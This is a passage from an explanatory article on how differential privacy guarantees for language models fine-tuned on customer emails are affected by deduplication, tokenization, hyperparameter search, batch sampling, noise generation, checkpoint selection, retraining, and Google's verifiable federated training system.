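Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, calculate what ordinary data preparation adds to ε. They use two quantities: p, the number of other records that can change when one record changes, and η, the distance that each of those records can move. For some basic pure-DP methods, with the other constants set to 1, the combined guarantee is

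total ε ≤ ε · (1 + η · p).

If a program replaces near-identical records with their average, each record moves only slightly. With η = 0.01 and p = 100, the total is 2ε, whereas group privacy would give about 100ε. Deduplication deletes records, which counts as a distance of 1, so with p = 256 the total is 257ε, hardly better than group privacy.

The result is useful for deduplication only when groups of near-copies are small. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf expect small groups in realistic data, but a DP guarantee cannot depend on that expectation. They also give no combined guarantee for deduplication followed by DP-SGD with randomly sampled batches, the standard method for large models.

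To cover unusual datasets, they use a procedure called propose-test-release. For deduplication, it could work as follows.

1. Propose a limit, for example that one record can affect at most ten others.
2. Calculate how many records would have to change before the data broke this limit.
3. Add random noise to that number. If the result is too low, refuse to train.
4. Otherwise, train with enough noise to cover ten extra changes.

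With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noisy number must exceed 14.5 to pass the test. The 256 altered images would fail, because adding the target is enough to break the limit. An attacker who planted them could stop the training but would learn little about the target. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf work out the details for a different preparation step, reducing the number of dimensions in the data. For a large collection of text, the second step might be very hard to compute.

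The company has two simpler options. It can remove duplicates only within each customer's emails, which doesn't weaken the differential privacy guarantee if the customer is the privacy unit. It can also remove passages that match a fixed public list. Neither removes private text that several customers share.

### Tokens and training sequences

Before training, a tokenizer divides the text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new token. If two pairs are almost equally frequent, a single email can determine which one the algorithm joins. That can change the tokens in every other email containing either pair, so the sensitivity can be as large as the dataset.

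The tokenizer's list of tokens can also reveal private text directly. GPT-2's list includes several Reddit usernames. Debenedetti and colleagues recovered the whole list from the model's answers alone, by measuring how much filler text pushed an earlier sentence out of the model's context. This took about 820 million queries, but the list usually comes with an open model's download. A company can avoid the problem by using a tokenizer built from public text.

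Packing emails into training sequences can also spread one email's influence. If a program joins all the emails and cuts the result every 1,024 tokens, adding a 50-token email shifts every later cut and so changes every later sequence. VaultGemma's guarantee avoids this by using the finished sequence as the privacy unit. A company that wants to protect customers could instead fill each sequence with emails from only one customer.

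### The cost of searching for good settings

Developers usually train a model many times to find good settings. Hu and colleagues tried 60 combinations of settings for each version of the Llama-2 experiments on leakage at a fixed ε. As in earlier studies, the reported ε did not account for this search. It covers one training run with settings fixed in advance, but the private data helped to choose the settings.

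If each of 60 runs has ε = 2, adding the ε values gives a total of 120. With Gaussian noise, μ grows only with the square root of the number of runs. It rises from 0.45 to about 3.5, which corresponds to ε ≈ 22 at δ = 10⁻⁶. That would allow the company to publish all 60 models.

Publishing only the best model can cost less if the number of runs is random. The company picks settings at random for each run and afterwards stops with a fixed probability γ. Under pure DP, releasing the best model then costs at most 3ε, however many runs there happen to be. The probability that a particular model wins is

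γ · q / ([γ + (1 − γ) · a] · [γ + (1 − γ) · b]),

where q is the probability that one run produces this model, a the probability that a run produces one at least as good, and b the probability that it produces a better one. One customer's data can change q, a and b by a factor of at most e^ε each, so the whole expression changes by at most e^(3ε). For ε = 2 the total is 6. The scores must come from public data or from the DP calculation itself. Similar rules exist for Gaussian noise.

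Searching for the best settings on public emails, such as the Enron collection, uses none of the privacy budget, but the settings that work best on those emails may not work best on the company's own.

### Batches as assumed and as run

The privacy calculation for DP-SGD usually assumes that each example enters each batch independently, with a fixed probability. Many training programs instead shuffle the data and take equal batches in order. With a million examples and batches of 5,000, independent sampling leaves a given example out of a pass 37% of the time. With shuffling, the example appears once in every pass, so an attacker has less uncertainty.

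The difference in the proven ε can be large. With independent sampling, the earlier example with σ = 1 had ε = 0.59 for one pass and 4.62 for a hundred. If the analysis doesn't count the privacy gained from random sampling, and puts a blank in place of a missing example, the same noise gives 4.9 and 97. The true ε for shuffled training may be well below these, but the developer cannot claim the smaller figures without a proof for shuffling. Ponomareva and colleagues ask developers to report whether the assumptions behind their privacy calculation hold.

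The program can avoid the mismatch by sampling independently, but batch sizes will then vary. The batches must also stay secret, because the analysis relies on an attacker not knowing which steps used Adler's emails.

### Noise on a real computer

Errors in generating noise can destroy the guarantee, even though this step uses no private data. The proof assumes exact Gaussian noise, but a computer can represent only certain numbers. If a generator returned only multiples of 0.5, and a sum were 0.3 with Adler's email and 0.2 without it, a published value of 1.3 would prove that the email was there. Real generators have far smaller gaps between values, but the same problem can occur. One solution is to round the sum to a grid and draw the noise from the same grid.

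The program also has to keep its random seed secret, because anyone who knows the seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it. Near and Darais say that DP software, like cryptography, is easy to get wrong, and recommend using existing libraries where possible.

Restarting after a crash can also leak information. If the program publishes the result of a step and then repeats the step with fresh noise, an attacker who sees both results can average them to reduce the noise. Averaging four results would halve the noise's standard deviation.

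### Choosing and updating the released model

DP-SGD's guarantee covers the model at every step, so the company can choose among checkpoints (saved versions of the model) without increasing ε if it tests them on public text. Testing them on customers' emails uses private data again. When two checkpoints perform almost equally well, one email can decide which the company releases, so choosing by their exact scores has no finite ε.

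A noisy comparison solves this cheaply. Suppose the company keeps back one email from each of 10,000 customers and limits each email's loss to between 0 and 10. One customer can then change the average loss by at most 0.001. A standard DP procedure, the exponential mechanism, chooses each checkpoint with a probability proportional to

exp(−ε · average loss / (2 · 0.001)).

At ε = 0.1, a checkpoint is about 148 times as likely to be chosen as one whose loss is 0.1 higher. The company adds the selection's ε of 0.1 to the ε of training, because the training data contains other emails from the same customers.

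An output filter that searches the customers' emails after release would remove the guarantee altogether. The company could instead block text that matches public books and songs or looks like a phone number, since neither rule needs the private emails.

If Adler later asks the company to delete the emails, retraining produces a second model from mostly the same data. Each customer who stays in the training data loses some privacy with every model, and these losses add up. After ten models with ε = 2 each, simple addition gives a total ε of 20, while the calculation for Gaussian noise gives about 7.3. Retraining on a fixed schedule is safer than retraining on request, because a new model released on request reveals that somebody asked for a deletion.

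Deletion can also undo earlier deduplication. If the program had kept Adler's copy of a message and removed a colleague's near-copy, running it again without Adler's emails would restore the colleague's copy. The new model could then learn the same code from that copy. The company also cannot recall an old model whose weights people have already downloaded.

### A training system that outsiders can check

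Customers normally have to trust a company's description of all these steps. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues at Google, 2024) described verifying DP guarantees on servers as an unsolved problem for federated learning. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution that Google now uses to train models for Gboard, the Android keyboard.

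1. Google publishes the exact training program in a public log.
2. A phone checks that the log contains the program, then encrypts its data and ties them to that program.
3. Google's servers run the program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides its memory from the operator and certifies which code is running.
4. A key service, which also runs in such an environment, gives the decryption key only to the published program.
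5. The program trains with DP, and only its noisy results leave the protected environment in readable form.

The older system depended on which phones were available at any moment. The new one collects all the data first, so it can spread each phone's contributions evenly. Over 5,000 rounds of training, a phone took part at most three times instead of eight. For the same guarantee, the new system needed a noise level of 5.16, compared with 9.54 for the old one.

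In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the need for corrections were about the same with a model from the new system as with the model then in use. The new model's zCDP privacy loss was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the older model. With Gaussian noise, zCDP equals μ²/2, so these values correspond to an ε of about 3.0 and 5.6 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

The design also addresses several of the problems above. Google's operators can see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so the privacy calculation does not count random sampling as added protection. If the program has published a model after round 200 and crashes in round 206, it can resume only from a state saved after round 200 or later, so it cannot repeat a published round with fresh noise. The decryption keys also expire, for example after 30 days, although Daly and colleagues describe this limit as best-effort.

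The log only shows which program may process the data, so somebody still has to check that the program satisfies DP. Daly and colleagues illustrate how such programs read and release data with a short example that adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to an unclipped running total. That would not provide a useful DP guarantee, and an auditor could see this from the code. Operators can also load settings without publishing them, so the auditor has to check that no permitted setting would weaken the guarantee. A program can rule out such settings by enforcing a maximum zCDP.

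The system also relies on the processor's security, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known weaknesses. *DIST-FL* (2026) found that, in existing federated systems of this kind, a malicious server can still manipulate inputs and outputs or roll the program back to an earlier state. Google's key service keeps a record designed to prevent such rollbacks.

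*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) introduced a related Google system for studying how people use generative AI on their devices. According to slides from a 2026 USENIX conference, a language model assigns labels such as "reminder" or "business meeting" to each user's transcripts. The system then limits each user's contribution to the label counts and adds noise, with ε = 1 per user for discovering the labels. The analyst can give the language model any instructions, because the model handles each user's data separately and the DP step comes last.

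### A complete statement for Adler's emails

Near and Darais say that evaluating a DP claim requires examining every layer of the pyramid, not just ε and the privacy unit. The company in the example could keep its total privacy loss low by using public data where possible and handling each customer's emails separately.

| Step | Added ε per customer |
|---|---|
| Fixed-rule filtering, and deduplication within each customer's emails | 0 |
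| Tokenizer and training settings from public data | 0 |
| First training run | 2 |
| Choice of checkpoint | 0.1 |
| One later retraining, with a new choice of checkpoint | 2.1 |
| Total | 4.2 |

A complete statement might then read as follows.

> The company fine-tuned two models on emails from 100,000 customers, using at most ten emails from each. The privacy unit is all the emails one customer sent. Replacing them with blanks changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^4.2, plus 2 × 10⁻⁸. This bound covers the preparation of the data, both training runs, both choices of checkpoint, and everything the models write without further access to the emails. The calculation assumes independently sampled batches, and the program samples them that way. The guarantee holds against someone who has both models and knows every other customer's emails, but not against someone who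 can read the stored emails, the random seeds or the memory of the training computers. It does not cover the models' original training data, other people's emails about a customer, users' prompts, or documents that a chatbot looks up. A public log identifies the programs, and the processor's certificate confirms that they ran.

If Adler's code is random and appears only in emails that Adler sent, an attacker with one guess finds it at most 0.67% of the time, even if all ten emails contain the code.

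The statement excludes some things, such as other people's emails about a customer, because nobody knows how to cover them. There is also no general method for removing near-copies across customers before DP-SGD while keeping a small proven ε for every possible dataset. An output filter that always blocks a private code when it is in the data, and allows it otherwise, cannot satisfy DP at all.

The final sentence of the statement is also beyond current practice for a model of this kind. Google has used its checkable system only for models with up to 10 million weights, about a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. A certificate from the processor cannot prove that nobody kept another copy of the emails. Phones running Gboard encrypt their data before uploading it, but an email company already has its customers' messages in readable form.
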